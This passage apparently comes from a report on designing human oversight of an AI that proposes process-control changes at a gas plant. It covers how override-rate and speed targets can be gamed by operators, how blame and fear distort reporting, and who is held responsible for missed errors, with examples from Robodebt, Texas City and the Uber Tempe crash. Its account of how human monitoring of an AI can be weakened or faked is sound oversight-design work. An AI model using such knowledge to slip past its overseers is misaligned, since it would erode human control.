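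A minimum override rate does less harm but achieves nothing. If crew B has to override 3% of proposals instead of its usual 2%, its easiest option is to reject ten steam changes too small to matter. The crew then looks more vigilant but still catches only 5 of the 20 errors.

Speed targets penalise operators for checking. The operator who rejected the proposal based on the stuck analyser took 2 minutes 35 seconds and would fail a one-minute target, while an operator who accepted the same proposal after 3 seconds would pass. Operators could also meet a target for responding to anomalies by nudging a set point before they have worked out what is wrong.

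The EDPS gives an example from outside industry, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 automatically matched income records to find welfare recipients who appeared to owe money. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices and had the authority to stop errors, but many processed the notices without proper review because their managers' targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

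Operators can feel this pressure even without an explicit target. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which people who oversaw AI recommendations on hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied. If managers at the gas plant praised every month of low steam use, operators might become reluctant to reject a steam cut, even if nobody had mentioned overrides.

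Using several measures together makes gaming harder to hide. Crew B's ten needless overrides would reduce the share of its overrides that were correct from 25% to 17%, and rushed approvals would lower the checking rate. But operators could learn to open the laboratory results before every approval without reading them. The catch rate for planted errors is probably the hardest measure to fake, as long as crews don't warn each other. Attaching no reward to any of these numbers is safer still.

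### Blame and reporting

The EDPS warns that people may hold back from overriding an automated system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. This fear may be partly why operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

A badly designed review makes this fear rational. If engineers check every override but only a sample of accepted proposals, as in the earlier example, they will look at every mistaken override but only about one in five mistaken acceptances. An operator who wanted to stay out of trouble would do best to accept any doubtful proposal. Sampling is still a sensible way to estimate a crew's catch rate, but only if nobody uses the sampled cases against individuals.

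After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the site did not encourage staff to report safety problems and that some feared retaliation if they did. Managers had also relied on a low rate of personal injuries, which is a poor measure of explosion risk. Similarly, if operators are afraid to record their real reasons for overrides, the log could make a plant look safer than it is.

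Reporting results by crew instead of by person makes measurement less threatening to operators. It also pools more data, which helps because even a whole crew encounters few wrong proposals. It offers less protection in a control room with one operator at the desk, because the crew's results then reflect only that person's work.

Operators are better protected when anyone who decides on pay or discipline cannot see individual records. In American aviation, pilots can report incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. A plant could have a trainer or safety engineer hold the individual records and pass on only totals and lessons.

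The separation can't be absolute, because the plant has to retrain an operator who repeatedly fails to handle a dangerous fault in drills, or change their duties. Airports act on individual baggage screeners' scores, but they have far more data. It took 159 tests to score one screener reliably. With five planted errors a month, a crew in the gas unit would need more than two and a half years to face that many, and a single operator on the crew would need even longer.

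### Who is responsible for a missed error

Some critics see human oversight as a way to shift blame from designers and companies to the operator. The EDPS quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls the operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Salgado-Criado mentions a similar criticism, that oversight gives companies a scapegoat. Detailed logs could make this worse, because they would record that a particular operator accepted the steam cut at 03:14 but not who decided to put the laboratory result on another screen.

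The same data can also be used to defend the operator. If all four crews miss the stuck analyser in the simulator, one person's carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Bainbridge concluded that a person asked to check a computer in real time "has been given an impossible task", and response times can show when this is true. If each check takes two and a half minutes, as it did for the steam proposal, an operator would need five hours to check one hour of changes by an AI that acts every 30 seconds.

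Operator error and poor design can also contribute to the same accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the distraction kept her from reacting in time and that Uber's system did too little to detect and limit such distraction. Replacing the driver would have addressed her distraction but not the weakness in Uber's system.

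The EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system left someone with an unmanageable number of alerts, instead of why that person didn't stop the failure. For investigators to answer that question in a plant, the record of each missed error has to include how much time the operator had, what the screen showed and how many other alarms were active. The plant should also send these records to the AI's provider, which can change the screen and find out whether crews at other sites miss the same errors.
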